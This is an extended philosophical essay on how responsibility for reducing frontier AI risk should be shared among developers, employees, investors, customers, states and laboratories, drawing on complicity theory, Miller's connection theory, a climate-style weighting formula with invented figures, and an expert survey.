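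| Person | Helps the developer (Lepora and Goodin) | Shares its aim (Kutz) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who trains models | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Buyer of newly issued shares | Yes, with money | Largely |
| Buyer of shares from another investor | Barely, by supporting the price | Largely |
| Schoolteacher with a subscription | Yes, very slightly | No |
| 30-person firm using a free model | Hardly at all | No |

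The argument that people who help build frontier AI are complicit is weakest in assuming that building it is wrong. Lepora and Goodin hold that nobody can be complicit in conduct that isn't wrong, and people as well informed as Häggström and Amodei disagree about whether building frontier AI is wrong. But some conduct is wrong on either view, such as running a dangerous test that one knows to be badly contained. An engineer who knowingly helps run such a test is complicit even if building AI is generally permissible.

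Katz thinks an agency that gives a government money only for the arts is still complicit in the ethnic cleansing the government carries out elsewhere in the country, perhaps because the gift makes the government look more legitimate. If the teacher said that she pays only for the harmless part of the business, her excuse would be weaker than the agency's because her $20 is not earmarked, though what she would be excusing is also far less serious.

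### "I only work in the lab"

Employees often say their own part is harmless. Kutz describes Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for research that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that this makes no psychological sense, since her daily work is intelligible only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that people are good at deceiving themselves, so Miriam might believe her own story without difficulty. Pauer-Studer instead asks whether someone's description of their job is coherent given their organisation's rules and aims.

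Her test is useful for safety researchers at frontier developers, who can say that they are there to reduce the risk. That claim is coherent if the company delays or changes models because of what they find, but much less so if their tests mainly provide the paperwork for releases that managers have already scheduled. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts that the vast majority of the companies' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling". In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes such a job as an important option for people who want to reduce the risk, but says its effects are hard to assess. A researcher inside the company can at least check what happened to her own recent reports.

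People who train the models can rely less on this defence. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, explains that some helpers are partners in the wrong, such as the lookout in a bank robbery or consultants who customise and install a database that an oppressive regime will use to track innocent people. By that standard, engineers who design a reckless training run are partners in it, and a cloud company's engineers may be too if they build a system specially for it.

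Keeping quiet is harder to classify. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* observes that people often condemn silence as complicity, even though it doesn't look like either a causal contribution or intentional participation. An employee who notices a hole in a test environment and says nothing is an easier case than most, because reporting it is part of her job and colleagues will take her silence to mean the environment is sound.

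### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by company from the day the letter appeared. Signers made up about 9.8% of the people who list Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including DeepMind. These are small minorities, but the totals presumably include many staff who don't work on training models, and people who didn't sign may not have been asked.

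The letter does not call for anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, but all would be better off if all slowed down. If that is right, employees are sensible to ask the government to make coordination possible, and doing so is more useful than private guilt.

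Few signers of the letter can have feared for their jobs, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in that way about its safety.

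Signing the letter can make a person's position harder to defend. Lepora and Goodin excuse people who could not have known that they were contributing to a wrong, but a signer has declared that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control them. If she keeps automating AI research, she can no longer claim ignorance, though she can still argue that a replacement would do the work less carefully. Her complicity gives her a reason to do more than sign, such as refusing work that speeds up the process the letter describes or telling legislators what she knows.

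Jacob Coxon went further in September, when he resigned from Anthropic after four months. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Giving up the shares makes him harder to dismiss as a salesman. Employees who stay can also be credible. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* notes that a call for safety may be more convincing from someone who would lose money by it, as a signer who owns shares in her employer would.

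Complicity creates a duty. If one of two equally skilled engineers spent last year on a reckless training run, only that engineer bears responsibility for it. The duty is serious for employees and for large investors who knew what they were funding. It gives a paying customer only a slight reason to choose the more careful company.

### Nationality, profession and industry

People can also have duties because of their relationships. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins imagines a mountaineer who gets hurt and needs help down the mountain. Everyone on the team owes him help. If the injury is serious, the strongest member should go with him in case he needs carrying, but if it is slight, his closest friend on the team should go because of their friendship.

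An American citizen or a computer scientist has a tie to the AI developers causing the risk, unlike a friend, whose tie is to the person in trouble. A woman whose brother sets fires doesn't owe his victims a new house. She may have a special reason to talk to him, but mostly because he might listen to her.

Nationality also seems to affect this duty mainly through the influence it gives people. Americans can vote for the politicians who have authority over most of the frontier developers. But a foreigner whom an American senator listens to should surely do more than an American who has lived abroad for decades and can no longer influence anything at home. Americans as a group can still owe something through their state, which can make decisions and act on them.

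A profession usually can't make decisions as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports that sceptics about collective responsibility deny that groups can form intentions. That goes too far for a company with a board, but it is right about AI researchers, who have no meeting where they could decide anything together. A scientist who trains models to spot diseased wheat does not have to answer for a frontier developer just because both use neural networks. It would be different if AI researchers had a licensing body, as doctors do. A profession that claims the right to discipline its own members takes on a duty to do it properly, and each member then shares that duty.

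Belonging to the same field can still help people act together. Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. In another open letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly considering an arrangement with the US military that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's argument that pressure on each company works only "if none of us know where the others stand", and staff at rival companies were well placed to tell one another where they stood.

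People who act in solidarity don't necessarily share the blame equally. Collins discusses Avia Pasternak's view that they ought to share responsibility for the result in equal parts, as when a group pushes a car out of the mud. Collins asks what happens if the group pushes too far and runs over the owner's cat. The person who was standing in front to check that the way was clear should come forward rather than hide among the others. Similarly, at an AI developer, a tester who warned that a model could escape owes less than the manager who ignored her.

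### Are ties morally arbitrary?

It can seem unfair to ask more of people because of things they did not choose, such as where they were born or, in most cases, which shares their pension fund buys. For example, if two people each become $10,000 richer by luck, one through a fund that holds AI shares and the other through a lottery, it is unclear why only the first should have to pay for AI safety.

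*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* answers this objection by saying that people owe the duty to particular victims. Men who gained from discrimination at the law firm owe something to the women at that firm, and they can't fulfil that duty by giving the money to some other unlucky person. This answer is convincing for the law firm but doesn't help much with AI. A catastrophe could kill anyone, so the fund-holder and the lottery winner would be protecting the same people, including each other. For gains that nobody sought, the objection seems mostly right, and it would be fairer to tax both of them according to what they can afford.

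This objection has much less force against ties that people choose. Shareholders who bought in after reading the warnings chose their tie to the developer, as did engineers working on a reckless training run. Some people have little choice about where they work, but engineers whom several rich companies want to hire usually do have a choice.

Even an arbitrary tie can be a fair way to decide who goes first. If one of the ten equally good swimmers on the beach is the drowning child's uncle, it makes sense for him to go in, since everyone will expect it and nobody has to discuss it. But the others should not leave him to bear the cost alone. If he ruins an expensive watch, all ten could reasonably chip in for a new one. Similarly, American researchers might be the natural people to start pressing American developers for restraint, but if the campaign needs $1 million, the researchers have no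 special duty to pay for it.

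## Combining the grounds into a share

Many non-creators have a duty on several grounds. A cloud company adds to the risk, profits from it and employs engineers who could help reduce it. The schoolteacher also adds to the risk, benefits from it and could give money to help reduce it, all on a tiny scale. To work out how much each owes, we have to combine these grounds. We can weigh them case by case, rank them in a fixed order, or assign them numbers and add them up.

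### Six connections

David Miller prefers to weigh them afresh. Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, took up the question of who should put a bad situation right, and he developed his answer, the connection theory, in the book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He was thinking of nations and poverty, but the theory can cover anyone who might help. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, lists the six connections that can link an agent to people in need:

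- **Causal responsibility:** the agent's conduct was one of the causes of their situation.
- **Outcome responsibility:** the agent contributed to it in a way that a reasonable person would have foreseen, with or without doing anything wrong.
- **Moral responsibility:** the agent is to blame, for instance because it was reckless.
- **Benefit:** the agent gained from the situation, even if it did nothing to bring it about.
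- **Capacity:** the agent is able to provide a remedy.
- **Community:** the agent and the people in need belong to the same community.

Outcome responsibility is the least familiar of these. A shop that wins customers from a rival is outcome responsible for the rival's losses, but it did nothing wrong and owes the rival nothing. In other cases people owe compensation for an outcome they never intended. Suppose a developer guards a model as well as anyone knows how, but thieves steal it and use it to attack hospitals. The developer may not be to blame, but it is outcome responsible because it built the model and could foresee that someone would try to steal it.

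One connection can be enough to make an agent responsible for helping. As the philosopher Thom Brooks points out, nations can owe help on Miller's theory even if they bear no causal or moral responsibility for the need. But Miller refuses to give any connection a fixed priority. In his view, holding anybody responsible is justified because people urgently need relief and some particular agent has to provide it. The connections are ways of finding that agent, and different ones work best in different cases. If an arsonist with plenty of money burns down a house, he should pay for it even if a richer man lives next door, so capacity can't always come first. If a cyclist brushes against a pedestrian who then collapses, a doctor across the street should treat her even though the cyclist had more to do with the fall, so causation can't always come first either.

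Dzah reports that the six connections weigh equally. This probably means only that none has priority in advance, since a strong connection of one kind should surely outweigh a weak one of another. Giving every connection exactly the same weight would also count the same facts several times. A reckless developer bears causal, moral and outcome responsibility for the danger it creates, so a single training run would count as three of the six connections, while a government's entire budget would count as one.

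### Brooks's criticism and two fixed orders

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, states that are to blame for causing deprivation elsewhere might not have to remedy it. No international mechanism holds guilty states accountable or ensures that the states which owe help provide it.

The same could happen with AI. If the mid-sized state can easily test models, a reckless developer could cite Miller to argue that the state should do the testing because it has the capacity, and the state could cite him to argue that the developer should do it because it was reckless. Even people who agree about the theory can disagree about the facts. Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory to argue that affluent people owe help because they contribute to the causes of global poverty and benefit from them, although Miller himself seems to deny that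 they do.

Part of this worry goes away if the state does the work and charges the developer for it. But somebody still has to decide how much to charge, and Miller's theory leaves that to judgment.

Assigning costs to groups in a fixed order would leave less to argue about. The obvious order puts those who created the risk first and those able to help second. Caney proposes roughly this for climate change, asking the advantaged to pay for what polluters cannot or should not pay for. This order suits AI in one respect, since the main creators are alive and rich, but it requires a sharp line between creators and everybody else. A cloud company that adds a tenth as much risk as a developer would be liable from the first dollar if it counted as a creator, and otherwise only for what the creators did not cover. Hundreds of millions of dollars could therefore depend on a small difference in how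 a lawyer describes the company's contract.

Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, thinks Miller's procedure has a flaw that earlier critics overlooked, and proposes a two-tier version. Dzah, who cites Brooks on nations that lack the capacity to help, has his own two-stage version, in which he first identifies everyone with enough capacity to provide the remedy and then uses the other connections to choose among them.

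The first stage, which uses capacity only as a limit on duties, can wrongly excuse people when no one can do the job alone. Dzah retells Virginia Held's case of seven strangers in a subway car, one of whom begins to strangle another. None of the remaining five could stop the attacker alone, but together they could stop him without serious injury. If we assessed the passengers one at a time, we would rule out all five as duty-bearers, and the victim would die. We therefore have to assess groups as well, including groups that do not exist yet, such as a set of governments that could sign a treaty.

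With that repair, Dzah's procedure works well for assigning tasks. Only governments can pass laws, so only they get past the first stage for that task, whoever created the risk. The procedure works less well for dividing a bill, because many actors can pay something and the second stage gives no rule for how much each should pay.

### A formula from climate policy

Governments have faced this problem since at least 1992, when they agreed in the United Nations climate convention to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This means that every country has some responsibility, but some have more than others. The phrase covers both what countries did and what they can do, but the convention doesn't specify how much each should count, and countries have argued about it ever since.

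Greenhouse Development Rights, a proposal that Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict developed in 2007 and 2008, supplies the weights. It gives each country an index, which is its percentage of the total global effort. The calculation has three steps:

1. Set a threshold of income below which people should be free to concentrate on escaping poverty. They chose $7,500 per person per year, adjusted for local prices.
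2. Measure capacity by adding up all income above the threshold. A person on $10,000 counts for $2,500 and a person on $5,000 counts for nothing. Measure responsibility by adding up emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from spending below the threshold.
3. Turn both totals into shares of the world total, and average them.

In the calculation for 2010, the United States had 36.4% of the world's responsibility and 29.7% of its capacity, for an index of about 33%. India, with about a sixth of the world's people, had an index of 0.5%. Because the calculation accounts for how income is distributed within each country, a rich person in India adds to India's share, while a poor person in the United States adds nothing to the US share.

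The same idea gives a simple formula for AI risk. Let *w* be the weight on causing the risk, a number between 0 and 1:

share = *w* × share of causing the risk + (1 − *w*) × share of capacity

The formula adds the two grounds, so either one is enough to create a duty, as in Miller's theory. If it multiplied them, a laboratory that had added nothing to the risk would owe nothing, however much it could do to help.

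### A worked example

Suppose only four actors exist: one frontier developer, the mid-sized state, the 30-person firm and the university laboratory. Every input in the table is invented.

| Actor | Share of causing the risk | Share of capacity | Owes at *w* = 0.9 | Owes at *w* = 0.5 | Owes at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 84% | 60% | 36% |
| Mid-sized state | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10.5% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
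| 30-person firm | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| University laboratory | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8% | 4% | 7.2% |

With equal weights, the state owes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325, or 32.5%. As weight shifts from causing the risk to capacity, the state's share grows more than fivefold and the laboratory's grows ninefold. The firm's share hardly changes, because it did little to cause the risk and has little capacity to reduce it.

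The developer owes more than anyone else unless the weight *w* is below about 0.26. Someone who cared only about capacity would still assign it a 30% share, and someone who cared only about causation would still assign the state 5%. So people who disagree strongly about the weight can agree that both owe something. They are much less likely to agree on whether the firm or the laboratory owes more, because their order reverses at a weight of about 0.55.

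If the whole effort costs $1 billion, the state owes $105 million at *w* = 0.9 and $545 million at *w* = 0.1. Even the larger sum is only about 0.11% of the state's $500 billion national income. The state could pay $105 million now while the rest is still in dispute.

No calculation can settle *w*. For money, it seems reasonable to give causing the risk a weight above one half, because the developers can be charged. For work that developers cannot do, such as passing laws or auditing themselves, the weight is irrelevant, and Dzah's first stage is the better guide.

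If creators had to pay first, a developer that could afford the full $1 billion would pay all of it. If it could afford only $700 million, the others would divide the remaining $300 million according to their capacity, with the state paying about $257 million, the laboratory $34 million and the firm $9 million. The state would therefore pay nothing or $257 million, depending on the developer's finances, whereas under the formula with equal weights it would pay $325 million in both cases. Anyone who thinks a rich creator should not be able to pass part of its bill to the public has a reason to favour making creators pay first.

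### Where the formula goes wrong

At equal weights, the firm owes $35 million, which is more than $1 million per employee. No firm of that size with thin profits could pay it. The formula divides a total regardless of what each party can afford, so it needs a ceiling like the limit on cost in the discussion of capacity. The climate index excludes poor people's income and basic emissions from the start. A similar exemption could excuse the firm from contributing to the joint programme, but not from dealing with the danger from its own model.

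The laboratory's $40 million is just as unrealistic, for a different reason. Its 8% of capacity is mostly skill in testing models, so it can contribute work but very little cash. Because a single figure for capacity doesn't show this, it would be better to calculate separate shares for money, skilled work and legal power. The laboratory's share of the skilled work might then be the largest of the four parties.

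Shares of causation are harder still to assign, because they must add up to one and the contributions of real causes often don't. Suppose a training run that adds one percentage point to the risk needs both a developer and the only available cloud company. Either could have stopped the run, so each raised the risk by the full point, and together they seem to have added two. Giving each a half share makes the total correct, but with ten indispensable suppliers, the same method would give the developer only one eleventh. A developer should not be able to shrink its share by using more suppliers. One remedy is to give more weight to whoever made the decision and best understood the danger, though this brings back the kind of judgment the formula was supposed to replace.

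Individual shares can also add up to less than the whole. Dzah takes an example from the political theorist Anna Stilz. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus, in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. An inquiry blamed poor organisation at the airline, which had led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees contributed, but none of them could reasonably have foreseen the disaster, so their individual responsibility adds up to less than responsibility for 257 deaths. The airline as a company is responsible for the rest. Likewise, the formula should assign a share to the developer as a company before anybody divides that share among engineers.

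The shares also depend on who is on the list. If ten more states join, each as capable as the first and none adding to the risk, the first state's share under equal weights falls from 32.5% to about 7%. This seems fair, since it now has help. The developer's share falls from 60% to about 47%. No matter how many such states join, it can never fall below 45%, because they do not reduce the developer's share of causing the risk. Under a rule based on capacity alone, the developer's share could keep falling toward zero as more states joined.

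People can use the formula to see where they disagree and how much the disagreement changes the share owed, but it should not persuade anyone that a laboratory owes exactly 4%.

### What 272 experts think

Real inputs would be better than invented ones, and the nearest thing to them is the survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

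Experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert rated only the kinds they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they scored the responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. People who are affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly scored 2 to 3, and users scored at most 3. Companies that supply computing power or data scored comparatively low. Vulnerability scores were nearly the reverse, with users and affected people at 4 to 5 for almost every risk.

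This fits the middle column of results in the table fairly well, with developers and the state far ahead of everyone else. It also suggests that the schoolteacher owes something, since a score of 2 or 3 means minimally or moderately responsible. But the study had no category for universities or for citizens as voters. The teacher appears only as someone who uses AI or suffers from it, which leaves out what may be her most useful contribution, her vote.

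The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. If these estimates are anywhere near right, an affordable joint effort would be well worth dividing up. They should be treated with caution, because a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may overestimate it and are not trained forecasters.

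### Three ideas in one score

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one score covering all three. Obligation is how far an actor should lead efforts against a risk, capability is whether it has the skills and resources, and causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

That makes it impossible to work out *w* from the results. Suppose an expert gives both a developer and a regulator a 5. She might think that the developer causes the danger and the regulator is best able to reduce it, or that both have a duty to lead. The comments suggest that the experts reasoned differently. One held developers primarily responsible because they decide how to design models, which is an argument from causation. Another thought that governments have even more responsibility than companies because they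 must protect the public, which is closer to an argument from role. A third excused affected people because they lack the leverage to reduce the risk, which is an argument from capacity.

The study also changes its definition of causal influence. In the introduction, an actor has causal influence if the harm would happen should that actor fail to act. The definition given with the results is about causing or contributing to the harm. A regulator that could have stopped a dangerous model but didn't has a lot of influence in the first sense and perhaps none in the second. The first sense is close to capacity, so anyone who used it would count capacity twice.

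Including obligation causes a different problem. If experts give developers a 5 partly because they already believe developers should lead, nobody can use the 5 to prove that they should. The scores also can't be read as shares. A party that scores 4 doesn't necessarily owe twice as much as one that scores 2, because the scale shows which score is higher but not by how much.

Researchers could fix much of this with another survey that has separate questions about who causes each risk, who could reduce it, who should act and who should pay. They could even have the experts divide 100 points among actors, as Saeri and colleagues did for levels of harm.

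### Is expert opinion evidence of a duty?

If 90% of engineers think a bridge is unsafe, people should stay off it, because engineers know about bridges. Experts on AI risk know who designs models, who can test them and where safeguards fail, so their answers are good evidence about causation and capacity, but they have no special knowledge of what people owe each other. Saeri and colleagues recognise this when they describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it concerns values and more data would not resolve it.

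Agreement on a moral question is still some evidence when people reach it after hearing one another's reasons. But about 79% of the panel members who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts saw earlier results before they revised their answers, so their final scores are not independent. Few of them worked for the actors they considered most responsible (nine gave a frontier AI company as their employer and twelve a government), and people agree more easily to duties that fall on others.

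The results may be more useful as evidence of what people expect. If nearly everyone expects developers and governments to act first, each developer and government has less excuse for waiting to see whether someone else will. That gives them a reason to begin, though it doesn't determine how much they ultimately owe.

### What large companies acknowledge

A later study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026), compares the experts' scores with what companies say in public. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 annual reports, policies and other documents, used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and had people check the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it recognised only that the risk existed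 or was relevant.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest, each extra point of vulnerability on the five-point scale went with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the likelihood of mentioning the risk. But companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts thought they were responsible for addressing. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

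Companies seem to report dangers to themselves more readily than dangers they create for others. That is understandable, because annual reports are mainly for investors, but it means outsiders cannot rely on companies to volunteer the information needed to work out shares of the duty.

The evidence about developers is weaker than it appears. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had sold shares to the public when Saeri and colleagues chose it. They also left out model cards, which describe individual models and are a likely place for developers to discuss a model's goals. Companies may also be addressing risks they don't mention. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was for.

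Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on the same short list of risks, plus others that depend on its industry's vulnerability and its role in AI. A bank that uses AI, for example, would report on AI-assisted cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on dangers from interacting AI agents because it deploys AI. This is another way to combine grounds of duty without having to weight them, since each ground adds its own task.

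Compulsory reporting may change behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But a company can measure its emissions far more easily than the chance of losing control of a model, so a similar rule for AI might change companies' reports more than their conduct.

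## When developers or others do not do their part

The shares in the worked example cover the whole cost only if everybody pays, and developers have reasons not to. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that frontier developers spend too little on safety, partly because they are racing one another. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming with or without him.

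If developers do spend too little, part of the needed effort is missing. Philosophers call this part slack. David Miller's chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013) mentions agreements to limit fishing, which give each country a quota small enough for the fish to survive if every country keeps to its own. When some countries overfish, the others have to decide whether they must now catch even less than they agreed to. Non-creators face the same problem when a developer skimps on safety.

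### What the others would have to pay

At equal weights, the developer in the worked example owes 60% of the cost. Suppose it pays only 30%. The other three owed 40% between them. To cover the missing 30% in proportion to their shares, each has to pay 1.75 times its original amount.

| Actor | Owes if everyone pays | Pays if the others take up the slack | Change on a $1 billion effort |
|---|---|---|---|
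| Developer | 60% | 30% | $300 million less |
| Mid-sized state | 32.5% | 56.9% | $244 million more |
| University laboratory | 4% | 7.0% | $30 million more |
| 30-person firm | 3.5% | 6.1% | $26 million more |

Someone might object that the firm should not pay more for the developer's default just because it once added a little to the risk. Dividing the slack by capacity alone would change the shares little, giving the state 58.2%, the laboratory 7.4% and the firm 4.4%. In practice, neither the laboratory nor the firm could raise the cash for even its original share, so nearly all the extra cost would fall on the state. If the state paid everything the developer did not, it would owe $700 million, or 0.14% of its national income. It can afford that, but it may still ask why it should pay what a rich company owes.

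### Reasons to refuse

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that people who do their fair share have done enough. According to a review of his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, his *compliance condition* is that morality should not demand more of people who comply than it would if everyone complied. Under this condition, the state would pay its 32.5% and stop, leaving the joint effort with 70% of the money it needs. Murphy reasons that helping others is a project for everyone who can help, and each person is responsible for only part of it. Duties not to harm are different because each person has them individually.

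Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, quotes Murphy's argument that a principle telling everyone to do as much good as they can makes the same demand of everyone, including those who ignore it, and so isn't unfair in the usual sense. Many people nonetheless take Murphy to be complaining about unfairness. Horton disagrees with Murphy's argument. He imagines a prisoner who does a month's extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then demands a second month, and says this can't be unfair because he treats every prisoner the same way. The prisoner still has a good complaint, and so does the state in the example.

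Miller's objection is about responsibility. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, report his view that people who fail to do their part are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's path. The failure is theirs, and it would be wrong to make people who complied make up for it. On his view, the developer's missing 30% therefore remains the developer's responsibility. Miller accepts that others may have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but he thinks nobody may force them to. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) also looks to responsibility for the best objection to extra demands, rather than to the size or unfairness of the sacrifice.

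### Reasons to take up the slack

Singer replies that other people's failure to give is regrettable but doesn't change how much suffering one more gift would prevent. Suppose ten adults could each save one of ten drowning children, and nine adults walk away. If a falling tree had blocked the nine instead, the remaining adult would clearly have to save as many children as she could, and the children are in the same danger in both cases.

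The post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) accepts that it is unfair to make people bear the burden of others' failures, but argues that leaving the victims without help is much more unfair, since they didn't cause those failures either and lose far more from them. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, adds that people already accept duties that exist only because somebody else did wrong. Nobody decent would refuse to help orphans just because a murderer, rather than an earthquake, killed their parents.

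She also argues that fixing shares permanently leads to absurd results. If one of the ten adults effortlessly saves all ten children, the other nine can't still have a duty to save one each. What people owe must therefore depend on what others have actually done. There is also no good way to choose when to fix the shares. For AI, it could be before the first frontier developer existed, today, or just after the next company joins the race, and the state's share would differ with each date.

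A commenter on the 2008 post describes a case that is closer to AI than the pond. If everyone in Nazi Germany had done their duty, Hitler would have abandoned his plan to murder the Jews, and ordinary Germans would have had to sacrifice almost nothing. Under Murphy's rule, they therefore owed almost nothing even while the murders went on. Likewise, if every developer refused to build systems it could not control, outsiders might have very little left to do, so Murphy's rule might require very little of them however reckless developers actually became.

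Horton offers a compromise in which unfairness counts against the extra duty, but how much it counts depends on the size of the extra burden. If two children are drowning and one of two passers-by refuses to help, the other should save both when doing so takes little sacrifice. If the second rescue would require a great sacrifice, the unfairness might excuse her from it. On this view, the laboratory has a strong excuse, but the state has a weak one because $244 million is a small part of its budget.

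### Bound and wronged

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with those who complain of unfairness, but thinks it comes from the people who default rather than from the principle that requires others to step in. If one of two swimmers does nothing and the other has to save both children, the idle swimmer wrongs both the child he should have saved, even though she survives, and the other swimmer, on whom he dumps his work.

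People who fail to do their part often excuse themselves by pointing to others who also failed. In one of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and there are three swimmers, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, and Smith and Jones save none. Jones says she did not add to the first swimmer's work, since he would still have had to save three if she had helped and Smith had not. Finley replies that both are to blame, because their failures together created the extra work and each could have done their own part.

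Other people's refusal to help excuses only those who are really willing to help. Suppose a poisoned man needs an antidote with two ingredients, and Smith and Jones have one each. If Jones rushes over with hers and begs Smith to bring his, she isn't responsible for the man's death when Smith refuses. If neither offers anything, both are responsible. Similarly, developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did are excused only if they do what they can alone, such as letting outside inspectors in.

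### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about whether unfairness among the helpers can reduce what they owe to the people in danger. Murphy defines the duty partly by each person's fair share, so on his view it can. Horton gives such unfairness some weight. Finley is inclined to agree with Anja Karnein that it doesn't count against the duty at all, and matters only for deciding what those who didn't do their part owe to those who stepped in.

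Karnein's position seems the most convincing. The state's duty to people who might die is separate from the developer's duty to the state. Miller can be right that the developer remains responsible, since both can be responsible for the same missing $300 million, the developer because it should have paid and the state because it still can.

The extra duty has limits. Stemplowska defends it only for people in dire need, and doubts that lecturers must mark their colleagues' exams or that parents must tidy up after a school event for those who went home early. People facing mass death would obviously be in dire need, but extra spending only slightly reduces the probability of mass death. At $5 million per life and with eight billion people alive, the state's extra $244 million is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by at least one in 164 million.

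Sometimes a partial effort is useless or harmful. Another commenter on the 2008 post imagines a patient who needs two doses of a medicine. One dose would only make him sick, so if someone else withholds their dose, a person with spare medicine should give both doses or none. A testing body with 70% of its budget might still do 70% of its work, but if it could only afford to skim developers' reports, its approval might give people false confidence. In that case, the state should pay the whole cost or spend its money elsewhere.

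### Whether anyone may enforce the extra duty

Miller thinks nobody may force those who have done their share to do more. Stemplowska, writing about states that refuse to take in refugees, thinks the duty to do more is always enforceable. Matthias Hoesch takes a middle position, under which a state that has done its share must still protect refugees who arrive at its border but may try to stop more from arriving. Stemplowska compares a state that does this to a lifeguard who has saved one swimmer and then fences off his part of the lake, knowing that the other lifeguards won't save anyone.

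Suppose a state that has refused refugees forces a state that has done its share to take more. Her boldest claim is that the second state must not resist if the refugees would otherwise get no protection, because it owes them its help. It can still complain about both the extra refugees and the coercion, and claim compensation for both.

A developer that neglects its own safety research and then persuades the government to fund it with taxes has done something similar. If Stemplowska is right, taxpayers shouldn't refuse to pay when the research is urgent and nobody else will fund it. They can still demand the money back, though, and they should check whether anyone can make the developer pay. A government with authority over the developer usually can.

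### The risk of subsidising developers

Taking up slack may also encourage people to leave more of their share undone. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that even people inclined to help would hold back if they knew others with more tender consciences would make up the difference. Finley replies that someone who doesn't do their share still does wrong, and so can't escape blame by relying on others. But he admits that this doesn't show whether people will be tempted to do so.

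With AI the temptation could make things worse than if nobody had helped. A man who leaves a rescue to others will probably go home, but a developer that saves money on safety can spend it on training a more capable model. Suppose that for each public dollar, the developer moves *c* dollars of its own from safety to training. A dollar of safety work removes *b* units of risk, and a dollar of training adds *a* units. The public dollar then reduces risk by

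*b*(1 − *c*) − *ac*

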